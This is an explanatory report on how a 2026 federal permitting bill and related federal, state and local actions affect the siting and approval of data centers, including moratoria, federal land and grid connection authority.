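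Supporters and opponents both exaggerated the permitting bill's effects. Earthjustice warned that it would speed up a "dirty data center buildout", while some backers said it wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both the backers' claim and the idea that the bill is an unqualified gift to the industry.

Federal land was one of the main disputes over the permitting law. *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026), a statement from the conservation group Center for Western Priorities, says Oregon's senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, delayed the Senate vote because of concerns about data centers on public land. Opponents also fear the law will lock in the administration's decisions about federal land, according to *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting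 fight* (Lavelle, 2026). A data center on federal land would largely avoid county zoning, but would still need power and usually water from local suppliers.

BAAJA doesn't cancel state or local moratoria. Developers build the vast majority of data centers on private land, where they need state and local approval. Liu and colleagues report that the law weakens some state powers, including the powers to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate transmission lines. Local governments still control zoning, and states still control many of their own permits.

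In June 2026, FERC declined to take over the connection of large loads to the grid, which states have historically controlled, according to Latitude Media. It did claim authority over the transmission studies.

The administration has also tried to persuade or pressure states directly. *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump demanded that New York reverse its pause and that Governor Hochul refused. An earlier order targeted state laws on AI itself, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It called for a proposal to override some of those laws through Congress but excluded state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

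Some conservatives want Trump to go further. In *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. A court would have to agree, and control of land use is among the oldest powers of state and local governments. The Justice Department also recently failed to end the lawsuit against xAI.

State governments have a clearer power to override their own cities and counties. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) says states have done this successfully for housing but probably won't for something as unpopular as data centers. Cities in San Diego County have adopted bans and moratoria, but a political science professor told Goldwasser (*San Diego cities push back on data centers*, 2026) that local action has limits. A city can keep a data center off its own land but cannot block one in the next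 county that uses the same grid.
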